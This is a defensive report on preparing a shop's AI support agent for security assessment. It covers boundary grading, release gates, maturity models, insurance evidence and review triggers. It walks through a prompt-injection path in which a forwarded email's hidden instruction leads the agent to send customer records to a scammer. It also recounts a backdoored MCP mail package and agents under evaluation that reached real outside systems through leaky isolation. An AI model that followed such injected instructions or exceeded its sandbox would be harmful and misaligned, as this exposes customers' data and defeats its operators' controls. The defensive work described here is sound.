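| Design review | A data-flow diagram that marks the trust boundaries | Practice, based on Microsoft's method |
| Design review | Access to somebody who knows how the system works | Practice |
| Penetration test | Consent from suppliers whose software the test will cover | Required by UK government guidance for its own digital services |
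| Penetration test | Written authorisation and an agreed scope | Practice, as Devansh recommends, though testing without permission may be a crime |
| Penetration test | A working system, or a test copy that matches it | Practice |
| Red-team exercise | A goal and a list of forbidden actions | Practice |
| Red-team exercise | A contact who can stop the exercise | Practice |
| Certification audit | An application that states the scope and relevant outsourced processes | Required by ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
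| Certification audit | The documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including a statement of which controls apply | Required by ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 |
| Certification audit | A completed internal audit before stage 1 | Practice, according to CertBetter |

A red-team exercise also needs the authorisation and supplier consent listed for a penetration test, because both involve attacking a live system or a copy of one.

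The shop could begin a design review this week, since the review requires only the shop's own diagram and an engineer's time. A penetration test may have to wait for the mail company and the model provider to decide whether to allow it. The shop should ask for their consent to the test before starting the review, so it can fix what the review finds while it waits.

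## How present and missing controls become a readiness decision

After the assessor checks the support agent's controls, the shop must decide whether to run a penetration test or fix something first. The decision depends on how the assessor combines the results from different boundaries and on what a missing control means.

### Three decision rules

Suppose the assessor grades each boundary from 0 to 3. As in Huang and colleagues' rubric, a 0 means no restriction and a 1 means a rule that exists only on paper. A 2 means software enforces the main restriction, and a 3 means the shop also covers the other known routes and regularly reviews how the control works.

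| Boundary | Grade | What the assessor found |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | 2 | Sender verification and an injection classifier, but nobody regularly reads the alerts |
| Stored memory and retrieval | 2 | Access checks on every search, but old notes have no source labels |
| Third-party components | 3 | Pinned packages, hashed tool definitions and an employee who reviews each change |
| Tool calls | 3 | A reference monitor for refunds, approvals tied to exact actions, and a log that staff review |
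| Outbound traffic | 0 | The agent can email any address, and the runtime can connect to any server |
| Administration | 2 | A private console with a second proof of identity, but nobody has tested the shutdown |

One way to decide is to average the grades, which gives (2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.0. If the pass mark is 2, the agent passes. Another is to require a minimum grade at every boundary. If that minimum is also 2, the agent fails because its grade for outbound traffic is 0.

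The open boundary gives an attacker a complete path to customer records. A scammer sends one of the shop's customers a fake delivery notice, and the customer forwards it to the shop to ask whether it is genuine. The notice contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's address and order history to an outside account. Sender verification succeeds because the email did come from the customer. The classifier misses the instruction, as classifiers sometimes do. The access check correctly gives the agent that customer's records, and the agent has permission to send mail. Nothing then checks the recipient, so the records go to the scammer.

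The shop can close this path by adding the recipient rule suggested earlier, which limits replies to the customer whose records the agent has read. That raises the outbound grade to 2, not 3, because a malicious software package in the runtime could still connect to any server until the shop adds a network allow-list.

With the new rule, the lowest grade rises from 0 to 2 and the agent passes the minimum. The average rises only from 2.0 to 2.33. The shop could have gained the same 0.33 by raising incoming content and stored memory from 2 to 3 each while leaving outbound traffic open.

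A higher pass mark doesn't solve this problem. If five of six boundaries are graded 3 and the other is graded 0, the average is still 2.5. With *n* boundaries, the highest possible average with one grade of 0 is 3(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 2.75 for 12 boundaries. An average can therefore hide a gap more easily when the assessor divides the diagram into more boundaries.

The third rule is a gate on a short list of mandatory controls. The shop might choose these five:

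- A limit on whom the agent can email.
- An access check on every search of customer records.
- Refund limits that the model cannot override.
- Separate credentials for the agent and the admin console.
- A shutdown that staff have tested.

The original system fails on the email limit and the shutdown. The recipient rule fixes only one of these, so the system still fails the gate even though adding the rule satisfied the minimum.

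| Rule | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 2 | Pass, at 2.0 | Pass, at 2.33 |
| At least 2 at every boundary | Fail, with a lowest grade of 0 | Pass, with a lowest grade of 2 |
| All five mandatory controls | Fail, with two missing | Fail, with the shutdown still untested |

The gate is the easiest of these rules to explain to a manager, and it works however the assessor divides the diagram. Its weakness is that it depends on a complete list of required controls. If the shop had left the email limit off the list, a tested shutdown would have been enough to pass the gate with customers' records still exposed.

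ONUG, a user group for large enterprises, reports in *Large Enterprise Requirements to Scale Agentic AI Part B* (2026) that its members regarded tool calls as an agent's riskiest capability. They also rated capabilities they would accept inside one trust domain as high-risk or unacceptable once an agent worked across clouds, business units or outside services. These are opinions rather than incident counts, but they suggest that a gate should at least cover actions with real effects and data that leaves the organisation.

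Rating a system by its lowest boundary grade is safer than averaging the grades, but one mistaken grade can reverse the result. Suppose a sound system has six boundaries, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly getting a failing grade. The chance that the system fails is then 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The assessor should therefore have someone recheck the lowest grade before anyone acts on it.

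Grades can also be too high where one boundary depends on another. The controls on tool calls are only as secure as the admin console, so grading them 3 when administration has a 2 is misleading. A cautious assessor can cap every grade at the grade for administration, which lowers the two 3s in the original table to 2s and the average to 1.67.

The best choice for the shop is to apply the gate first and then the minimum. A minimum of 2 suits a penetration test because the tester then has a working control to attack at every boundary. An outside design review needs no minimum because part of its purpose is to find missing controls.

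### What a missing control can mean

The assessor gave outbound traffic a 0 after looking for a restriction and finding none. But a control can be missing from an owner's list for at least five reasons, and the assessor needs to ask a different question about each.

| Explanation | Example at the outbound boundary | The assessor's next question |
|---|---|---|
| There is no control | The agent can write to anyone | What is the worst thing that could leave today, and who will fix this? |
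| A control exists, but nobody documented it | A former engineer set up a filter on recipients | Can you show me the setting, and who would notice if it changed? |
| A supplier owns the control | The mail company blocks suspicious messages | What has the supplier promised in writing, and does it apply to our account? |
| Another measure compensates | An employee reads every reply before it goes out | Would this stop the same attack on a busy day? |
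| The design has removed the boundary | The agent writes only drafts, and no outbound tool or network connection exists | What other route remains, and what change would bring the boundary back? |

The assessor should record "unknown" rather than 0 until these questions are answered, because a 0 means the shop has to build something, when it may only need to find something out. Huang and colleagues gave a 0 wherever evidence was missing, which is a cautious way to compare projects but a poor way to decide what an engineer should do next. An "unknown" still blocks approval, because the assessor can't say that the boundary meets the minimum.

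An undocumented control may get a good grade as soon as the assessor tests it, but it still needs an owner. Without one, the next engineer may delete a filter that looks unused. If the shop finds the former engineer's filter and assigns it to the infrastructure team, the shop can close the finding the same day without buying anything.

Supplier controls take longer to assess because the shop needs evidence it doesn't have. The mail company's filter may also address a different danger, since it could be very good at catching spam and still deliver a polite email containing one customer's order history. The assessor should therefore ask about the specific attack, not only whether the supplier "has outbound security".

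A compensating control needs a similar comparison. The employee who reads replies before they are sent could stop the forwarded-notice attack by noticing the strange recipient, so the control addresses the right risk. But if the shop sends hundreds of replies a day, tired employees will miss some strange recipients. Relying on this check could be acceptable for the two weeks it takes to build the recipient rule, and the record should state the date that period ends.

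Removing a boundary is often the strongest option, but also the easiest to claim wrongly. A shop that removes the mail tool may forget that an employee's browser can still leak data when it loads an image in a draft. The record should keep the boundary and note how the design removed it, because a supplier's update could restore the mail tool.

Averages work badly when a boundary has been removed, because the same system can get different scores depending on how the assessor counts that boundary. If the shop really had removed outbound traffic, the assessor could count it as 0 and get 2.0, leave it out and get 2.4, or count it as 3 and get 2.5.

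### OWASP's adoption maturity model

A company with dozens of agents may first want to know which of them it should not be running at all. The Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, part of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, compares what a company has deployed with how well it governs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), a report on the model's launch that June, lists these deployment tiers:

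| Tier | What the company has deployed |
|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
| AT1 | An assistant that a vendor built into its product and fully controls |
| AT2 | An AI platform that uses the company's data but cannot run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | An agent that staff set up without writing code, and which acts on real company data |
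| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code |
| AT5 | A custom agent whose identity, tools and boundaries the company controls |

The other axis has four governance levels. At Level 0, the company doesn't recognise that agents bring risks of their own. At Level 1, it runs pilot projects without defined limits on what agents may decide. At Level 2, it has formal policies, a named owner and human approval for high-impact decisions, but monitors its agents only periodically. At Level 3, it monitors them continuously, can pause them with a kill switch, and enforces its policies through machine-readable rules.

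The list of deployment tiers has six entries and ends with a custom agent, but the magazine also describes the deployment axis as extending to multi-agent and federated systems, which have no tier of their own. A company that reports its tier should therefore give the tier's definition as well as its number, and say which version of OWASP's report it used.

Ariel Fogel, who co-led the report and works for the AI security company Pillar Security, presented the combinations as a coloured table. In green cells, governance matches the deployment. In yellow cells, security and governance teams may not have full oversight. In red cells, the company has deployed something without the right level of governance, and Fogel advised against operating there.

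A company with too little governance can either invest in controls designed for agents, such as live monitoring and short-lived credentials, or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough. The shop could stop the agent from handling refunds this afternoon, whereas continuous monitoring might take months to set up.

The support agent is at AT5, because the shop built it. The shop's governance is probably at Level 2, since it has named owners and requires approval for large refunds but doesn't monitor the agent continuously. Removing the refund tool would make the agent much safer without changing its tier, because the shop would still have built it.

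This example shows that a tier number alone is a poor measure of danger, because the tiers combine who built an agent with what it can do. An AT4 agent that runs code with administrator privileges could do far more damage than an AT5 agent that only answers questions about deliveries.

The governance level is also too broad to show the shop's gap. A company could have dashboards, a kill switch and machine-readable policies and still let its agent email anyone. The model is most useful for choosing which agents to examine first, and the boundary grades are better for deciding what to fix. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's project on generative AI security, similarly recommended that companies find their most advanced agents, start with the riskiest, and decide for each whether to improve its controls or limit what it can do.

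### Release gates and a readiness checklist

A rule also needs people who can enforce it. Version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP's system for scoring the severity of weaknesses in agents, proposes two groups for this. An AI Governance Board of senior managers decides which kinds of agent the company may use, where they may run, and the minimum controls for each risk level. A separate committee of security, privacy and engineering staff classifies each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk before deployment and again at major changes.

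The classification determines how much testing the agent needs and whether it requires further approval. A low-risk agent may go through fewer steps, while a high-risk one may need additional red-teaming and approval from a small release committee. The shop probably doesn't have enough managers for two committees. It could get much of the benefit by requiring sign-off from someone who understands the agent but did not build it.

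The committee uses AIVSS scores along with its own judgement. The scoring begins with CVSS, a widely used scale on which ordinary software flaws receive up to 10 points. It then adds an uplift for features that make an agent more dangerous:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten risk factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The risk factors include the agent's autonomy, tools and memory, and each counts as 0, 0.5 or 1. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant so that it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, the factors add up to 6.5, the threat multiplier is 0.97 and the mitigation factor is 1. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98, which brings the final score to 7.1 and moves the flaw from Low to High severity.

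OWASP concludes that when most of a score comes from the uplift, the company will gain more from limiting the agent's autonomy and tools than from patching the flaw. This agrees with the advice in the maturity model to reduce autonomy when governance falls short.

The scores are less helpful for dividing agents into High, Moderate and Low. OWASP scores ten scenarios, one for each of its core risks, and rates seven as Critical and three as High. The scenarios are meant to be serious, but the results suggest many agents with tools and memory would score near the top of the scale. OWASP also describes the release gates without giving a score at which an agent must stop, so the committee still has to decide.

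An approval should lapse when the system changes. OWASP calls for a new assessment after material changes to the architecture, including new tools, models, memory stores or outside connections. Significant new attack techniques and scheduled risk reviews are also reasons to reassess.

De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, proposed a broader checklist. Their system helps security analysts search a company's activity records for signs of an attack. The AI model proposes a search, and a separate program called a broker decides whether it may run. The researchers warn against treating the system as ready because the prototype works or its searches look plausible. Their checklist has six areas:

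| Area | Condition in the paper | What it could mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Problem fit | The task needs this kind of system, and simpler tools can't do it adequately | Canned replies would not answer most of the emails |
| Data | The team knows the data sources, how long records last and who maintains their structure | Somebody maintains the order records and help articles |
| Controls | The team has documented and tested its policies, permitted sources and approval rules | The refund and recipient rules work in tests |
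| People | Users, engineers and reviewers understand their roles | Staff know how to judge a refund request |
| Evidence | Baseline results, test cases and pilot measurements exist before the system expands | The shop has measured false alarms and failed attacks |
| Operations | Monitoring, cost limits, escalation and a way to undo the deployment exist | Staff can switch to answering emails themselves |

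Only the third area is mainly about controls at boundaries. The others matter more for deployment than for a penetration test, which can begin before the shop has trained all its employees.

De La Cruz and colleagues also don't let a strong area make up for a weak one, which is close to the minimum rule. On their scorecard, a technically capable system should not go into production if its audit records are incomplete, its costs are unstable, its users don't understand its output or nobody clearly owns it.

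Their review board also has a list of conditions that stop a deployment, including excessive privileges, missing audit logs, no way to undo the deployment, and the ability to change live systems. The last condition makes sense for software that should only read records, but it would block the shop's support agent, which was built to issue refunds and has to change a record for each one. A company that adopts another organization's list should therefore check what kind of system it was written for.

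The paper sets a stricter numerical target for safety failures than for mistakes. Before a pilot, at least 95% of the proposed searches should match the structure of the data, but the broker must block 100% of the unsafe requests that testers plant. The lower target makes sense because an invalid search usually wastes an analyst's time, while an unsafe one might expose private data. The paper is a design proposal, and De La Cruz and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the framework works in production.

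### Who validated the claim

Any of these rules can give a false result if the grades are wrong. Saleme points out in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* that OWASP's maturity model doesn't record who checked a company's claims. Suppose two companies place themselves at governance Level 3. One relies on its own red team's word, while the other has been independently assessed and has published evidence that others can reproduce. They occupy the same cell, but a customer has much better reason to trust the second.

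Saleme proposes a third axis for the type of evidence. His example, from an evaluation of payment systems for agents, has five classes. From lowest to highest, they are reading documents, observing how a system responds to a request, observing the completed payment, replaying attacks, and confirming that one user's data stays separate from another's. Each class limits what the evaluator may claim.

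For the shop, the difference matters most with refunds. If the runtime blocks a £900 refund, the assessor can say that it blocked that request. To claim that nobody can obtain £900, the assessor must also check what the payment service paid out, because the money might have been paid through another route.

The criticism is correct, but the five classes only partly answer it. They describe how a control was tested, and a company could run even the most demanding test itself. Saleme's comparison with SOC 2 has the same problem, since Type 1 and Type 2 reports differ in what the accountants examine, but independent accountants write both. A useful record should therefore include who ran the test as well as the type of test. Saleme also requires that an outside reviewer be able to repeat the evaluation, which makes a company less likely to exaggerate its results.

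Survey answers also give some reason for caution about self-assessment. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports a survey in which 92% of respondents were confident that their governance could keep up with changes in agentic AI, and 65% of enterprises had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 57% were confident and had also seen an agent exceed its scope.

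Confidence is weak evidence that any particular control works, because confident companies so often have out-of-scope actions too. These actions don't prove that governance was poor, since a company with good monitoring may notice more of them. Only 29% of the affected enterprises reported a measurable impact, such as exposed data or financial loss.

The shop can easily deal with the criticism by adding two columns to its table of grades, one for who checked and one for how. The entry for outbound traffic might then read "2, infrastructure lead, one refused message". A customer could accept that for a low-risk system or ask for an outside test.

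### When to bring in outsiders

People disagree about whether an outside assessment should wait until the owner has fixed the gaps it knows about. The argument for waiting, which is also the reasoning behind the working rule, is that outsiders would mostly report gaps the owner could have found alone. If testers spend three days of a ten-day test on the support agent's ability to email anyone, the owner has spent 30% of the fee on a description of a problem it already knew about.

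An easy route can also distract testers from harder ones. A tester who can have customer records sent by email has little reason to try extracting them through domain-name lookups. After the shop fixes the email gap, it may have to pay for another test to learn whether the harder route works. Testing before the fix mainly makes sense when managers have ignored the gap for months, because an outsider's report may persuade them to pay for the repair.

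Testing early is useful because the owner can grade only the boundaries it has drawn. If nobody at the shop realises that the admin console loads images from the internet, the diagram will have no outbound arrow from the employee's browser, and the agent could earn a 3 at all six boundaries while still leaking data through an image link. More internal work on the same diagram may never reveal the mistake, but someone who has seen this attack elsewhere might ask about it within an hour.

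Early findings are also easier to act on. Removing a field from the mail tool takes little work before launch, but much more once other software depends on it. SecureWorld reports that 67.8% of respondents had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment, which the survey report interprets as governance arriving too late. The figure only partly supports that reading, since some of those deployments may have deserved to be delayed or stopped.

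Both arguments are sound, but for different kinds of assessment. Waiting makes sense before a penetration test with a fixed number of days, and even more sense before a certification audit, because an unresolved fault can delay the certificate. Going early makes sense for a design review, in which an outsider questions the diagram before anyone attacks the system. It also makes sense for a short exploratory test on a copy of the system with invented customers, as long as the shop wants to find missing boundaries and doesn't need a formal result.

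De La Cruz and colleagues' evaluation plan follows a similar order. It starts with planted unsafe requests and synthetic data, then moves to replays of past incidents, a simulated attack in which attackers and defenders work together, a supervised pilot, and limited production. Each stage supports a stronger claim than the one before, so a good early result justifies the next stage but not a claim that the system is secure.

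The shop could add the recipient rule now. While its suppliers decide whether to consent to a penetration test, the shop could also test the shutdown and invite an outside engineer to spend a day reviewing the diagram. The penetration test should follow once the gate and the minimum are met. A red-team exercise should wait longer because it also tests whether staff notice an attack, and nobody at the shop regularly reads the classifier's alerts yet.

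## How well readiness findings hold up in practice

A readiness decision assumes that a system with better controls is less likely to be harmed. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary business computing, where insurers can compare what companies said about their controls with the insurance claims they filed.

### Questionnaires and insurance claims

An insurance broker's 2023 report, Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, makes this comparison. The broker matched companies' yes-or-no answers on a security questionnaire with a year of claims and reported incidents, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it calculated a ratio:

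Signal strength = P(incident | company answered no) ÷ P(incident | company answered yes)

A value of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often as companies with it.

| What the question asked | Signal strength | Companies that answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does software enforce secure settings and reapply them? | 5.58 | 96% |
| Does the company manage administrator rights on staff computers? | 2.92 | 35% |
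| Does it aim to fix high-severity flaws within seven days? | 2.19 | 24% |
| Does it send staff test phishing emails at least once a year? | 1.76 | 89% |
| Does it aim to fix critical flaws within seven days? | 1.57 | 53% |

The top question is about a control that stays in force automatically, which is closer to operating effectiveness than to a setting somebody once chose. But its score is shaky because only 4% of companies answered no. Suppose there were 1,000 companies, with ten incidents among the 960 that had the control and two among the 40 that did not. The incident rate would be 4.8 times as high without the control, but one fewer incident in that group would halve the ratio to 2.4.

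Most incidents happen at companies that have the control. If both figures in the first row cover the same companies, about 81% of those with an incident had answered yes. A missing control is therefore a useful warning, but having a common control is only weak evidence that a company will avoid an incident.

Of the two questions about fixing flaws, the promise to fix high-severity flaws quickly was a stronger signal than the promise to fix critical ones quickly, even though critical flaws are more urgent. A likely explanation is that a company able to fix even high-severity flaws within a week has a well-run security team, and the team's other work accounts for part of the difference.

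Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, did worse. Companies that required it for all administrator accounts scored 0.85, meaning they had incidents about 18% more often than those that did not. Companies that answered yes to all three questions about it scored 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that the control helps only when a company applies it broadly. That may be true, but partial use should not make incidents more frequent. The two groups probably differ in other ways, or the result is chance.

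### Why companies with controls differ from those without

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies of how well security measures work, 11 from industry and seven from universities. They found that the most effective measures were reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that an attacker can reach) and fixing known flaws quickly. They concluded that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one.

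Multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by 99% in a Microsoft study of individual accounts, but it was the weakest of 11 controls in Marsh McLennan's study of whole companies. Woods and Seymour suggest that the results differ because companies roll it out unevenly, or because Marsh McLennan's clients face more capable attackers. Microsoft was also evaluating its own product, and a company is unlikely to publish evidence that its product fails.

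The clearest sign that factors other than the control itself affect outcomes comes from a study of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Of the victims with multi-factor authentication, 69% paid, compared with 81% of those without. A second login step has no obvious effect on a company's ability to restore its files, so organisations that adopt one are probably better prepared in general.

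The size of an organisation can also outweigh the effect of its controls. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security measurements explained another 3%. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious.

Incidents can also lead organisations to adopt controls. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* found that organisations were more likely to assess their suppliers' security formally if they had suffered an incident. A researcher who looked at only one year of data could find that organisations with supplier checks had more incidents and wrongly conclude that the checks were useless.

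Despite these problems, Woods and Seymour consider a correlation a reasonable guide when several studies agree and engineers understand why the control should work. Both list an affiliation with Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data the review uses. However, the review mostly recommends routine maintenance, which is hard to sell because an IT team can do it from public guidance.

Later data from the same broker partly supports the point about implementation. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25% increase in the share of computers with detection software was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If the steps compound, going from no coverage to full coverage would correspond to a fall of about 34%. This gradient is better evidence than a yes-or-no comparison, although companies that cover every computer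 may also be more careful in other ways.

A control can also become too common to be informative. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), a summary of the broker's 2025 findings, says multi-factor authentication is now nearly universal and so distinguishes companies less well than it did. It now matters whether the authentication covers all accounts and resists phishing. AI controls could also become less informative if every supplier learns to give the same answers.

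### Cyber Essentials

A certificate might be a better signal than a questionnaire because someone outside the company has checked the answers. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme covers firewalls, secure configuration, user access, protection against malicious software, and security updates. At the basic level, a certification body verifies the company's self-assessment. The higher level adds independent testing of a sample of the company's systems.

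Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It did not try to measure the scheme's effect on the number of attacks, because attacks on any one organisation are rare and victims often don't report them. Most of its results are therefore opinions. For example, 82% of users were confident that the controls protect them against common threats. Among users who managed suppliers through the scheme, 8% said incidents had fallen, 35% said they had not and 57% could not tell.

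The strongest figure comes from insurance claims. Pye Tait Consulting quotes NCSC's finding that, in 2022, organisations with a certificate made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. NCSC later gave a figure of 92%, which came from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. The UK government has cited the 92% figure as "proving it works".

The figure doesn't prove that certification reduces incidents. Certificate holders are unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible UK organisations held a certificate in early 2024, and Pye Tait Consulting itself warns that users may be predisposed to good security. Insurance claims are also an imperfect count of incidents. Some holders told the evaluators that they had larger policies elsewhere, and they might claim on those instead after a serious attack.

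Pye Tait Consulting's earlier study of the scheme found that organisations mostly sought certification because a contract or customer required it, not because they wanted better security. This is a fair reply to the objection about selection bias, but companies that win such contracts may also differ from the rest. A before-and-after study of the same organisations would help separate these effects. The evaluators considered one but chose a comparison group, partly because it was quicker.

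The evaluation also cites a study by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities tested. A later version found 98.5%, but Woods and Seymour point out that it tested randomly drawn vulnerabilities on four imaginary companies that were assumed to install updates promptly. Real attackers choose the vulnerabilities that suit them, and real companies fall behind with updates.

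Insurers have a financial reason to predict cyber risk accurately, but Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, report that they struggle to tell higher-risk customers from lower-risk ones, partly because they see little of what happens inside a company. A customer who reads the shop's readiness report also has to judge risk without seeing much of what happens inside.

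### What carries over to AI deployments

All of this evidence concerns ordinary IT and includes no measurements of prompt injection, agent memory or tool-call permissions. Gekker and colleagues called for studies of this kind in July 2026, which suggests that evidence on AI deployments was scarce at best.

The support agent runs on ordinary servers and accounts, and the findings apply directly to those. For the rest of the agent, two cautious inferences seem reasonable. The shop should care more about how completely a control covers its boundary than about whether the control has a name. It should also look for things to remove, because removing the agent's refund tool is like closing a port on a server. The numbers should not be carried over, because a score of 5.58 for secure settings does not measure the value of an injection classifier.

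### Fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp

Without statistics, we can at least use incidents to check whether a kind of evidence is trustworthy. The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark. Its publisher released version 1.0.16 on September 17, 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. One line added in that version sent a hidden copy of every email to the attacker's server. People downloaded the package more than 1,643 times before it was removed, though one user can account for several downloads.

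Users would have believed the supplier was trustworthy because of the publisher's reputation and record. Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, describes the publisher as a software engineer who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The first 15 versions of the software worked as described.

The package's 15 clean releases were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if each release had the same independent chance of being malicious, 15 clean ones would leave a 95% upper bound of about 18% on that chance. And the releases weren't independent, because the publisher decided when to attack and had good reason to wait until people trusted the package.

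Asking the email company, Postmark, would have revealed from the first version that the package was unofficial. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm, the public registry where users found the package. An assessor checking whether a package is official should therefore ask the supplier whose name is on it.

For users who knew and accepted that the package was unofficial, the useful check was to compare each new version's code with the previous version's. Pinning the version would have given them time to do this. Early adopters who searched a public list of malicious packages would not have found this one in time, at least in OSV's database, where its entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from September 26, nine days after the release.

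For the reasons given earlier, neither a hash of the tool's definition nor a network allow-list would have caught the backdoor. The shop's rule on recipients would also miss it if the rule was checked before the package added the extra address. To catch the backdoor, the shop would have to send a test email and compare the mail service's record of recipients with the one address the agent requested.

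### Lists and isolation that did not hold

CVE-2026-22708, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes a coding tool whose list of approved commands an attacker could bypass. Users believed the list protected them, and the natural evidence for that control was the list shown in the tool's settings. That evidence reaches only the "configured" rung of the ladder.

The assessment did not include an attempt to bypass the list of approved commands. A tester could try harmless commands that are not on the list, then commands that run inside an approved command or change the conditions under which it runs. The shop's refund monitor needs the same kind of test.

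In several other cases in 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached real outside systems because their isolation was incomplete or misconfigured. Their test environments were believed to be sealed. A design document or settings file can indicate that an environment is sealed even when a connection is open. Running the firewall test described earlier from inside the environment, before the agent started, could have exposed the open connection.

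These cases occurred in test environments, where evaluators may deliberately set an agent to attack things, so they provide little evidence of how often a customer-service agent would escape its limits. They still matter when preparing for a penetration test, because the shop's test copy will face deliberate attacks. If that copy still holds a working mail credential, a successful injection could send real emails to customers. The test copy's isolation is therefore also a boundary, and it needs its own named control before testing starts.

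These incidents don't give a failure rate, because they came to light when something went wrong and nobody has counted the command lists and test environments that held. It is also easy to name the right check once the fault is public. The incidents do show that a control can fail despite a good reputation, a visible setting or a careful design.

### How a sound finding expires

A finding can be correct on the day of the test and wrong a month later because the system has changed. Suppose the assessor sends 300 different attacks to the shop's support agent in March, and none succeeds. In April, the model provider replaces the model. The March result doesn't show whether the new model resists injection better or worse than the old one.

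Giving an agent a new tool changes the harm that a successful injection can cause, though earlier injection tests may still describe the model fairly well. If a shop lets its refund agent issue gift vouchers, for example, the finding that the agent cannot pay out more than the refund cap is out of date, even though the refund policy is the same.

Changes to a prompt are easy to overlook because an employee can make one in a minute without touching any code. For example, someone may add "Be flexible with long-standing customers" to the system message to reduce complaints. The coded refund limits still hold, but any finding that relied on how the model usually behaves needs retesting. A supplier's update may also reach the agent without any action by the shop, especially if the supplier hosts the software.

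Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions from audits of frontier AI developers can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state its assumptions and the conditions under which it remains valid, and that it lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

For the support agent, such a finding might read: "On March 12, the runtime could reach only the payment service, the mail company and the model provider. This holds while the firewall rules match the attached hash and all the agent's containers send their traffic through this firewall. The finding expires after 12 months even if both conditions still hold." A customer who reads it in September can ask whether the firewall rules still match the hash.

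Automatic expiry works only for conditions that somebody can observe. The shop can compare a hash every night, but for the rented model it can rely only on the provider's notices and its own regular tests.

Those tests need a sensible alarm threshold. Suppose the shop tries 60 independent attacks each night, and the agent normally falls for 1% of them. An alarm triggered by a single success would go off on about 45% of ordinary nights, and staff would soon ignore it. Requiring three successes cuts false alarms to about 2% of nights, but if the success rate rises to 5%, that alarm will miss the change on about 42% of nights. Combining several nights' results makes it easier to tell a real change from chance.

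### Annual review and review after changes

Many schemes review a system on a fixed date. A Cyber Essentials certificate, for instance, lasts one year. A yearly date is easy to plan for and remember, and customers can check it quickly. But if, on the first of every month, an organisation makes a change that affects the findings, a January assessment describes the running system for at most one month of the year.

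Reviewing a system after each change keeps the findings closer to the real system, but it depends on somebody noticing the change. It also misses slow decline, because no event triggers a review. Employees may gradually stop reading refund requests before approving them, and new attack methods can weaken a filter that nobody has changed. If every small edit triggered a full assessment, the shop would stop either improving its agent or reporting its edits.

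Brundage and colleagues therefore propose three kinds of checks. Auditors periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. Major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, trigger their own reviews. Software continuously monitors what changes fastest, including settings that drift from their approved values. The proposal is meant for companies with far more staff than the shop, but a small company can follow the same pattern if each major event leads to a short check instead of a new assessment.

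| Trigger for the support agent | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the model | Injection tests and false alarms |
| Somebody edits the system message or a prompt template | Injection tests, and sample cases near the limits of the refund policy |
| The agent gains a tool, or a tool's definition changes | The data-flow diagram, the tool's permissions and the most harm the agent could now do |
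| A package or the mail supplier's server gets an update | The changed code where the shop can see it, and the recipients of a test email |
| Somebody changes a firewall rule, a credential's permissions or a refund policy | One forbidden request by each known route |
| An incident occurs, or refused actions rise without explanation | Every boundary on the path the attacker may have used |
| The owner of a control leaves | Whether the new owner can find the control and run its test |
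| Twelve months pass since the last full review | The whole diagram, compared with the running system |

The shop can attach most of these triggers to work it already does. It can set the program that releases a new prompt to block the release until the injection tests have run, and it can add a field to the form for departing employees that lists the controls each person owned. The supplier may change the hosted mail server without notice, so the shop should send the test email every week.
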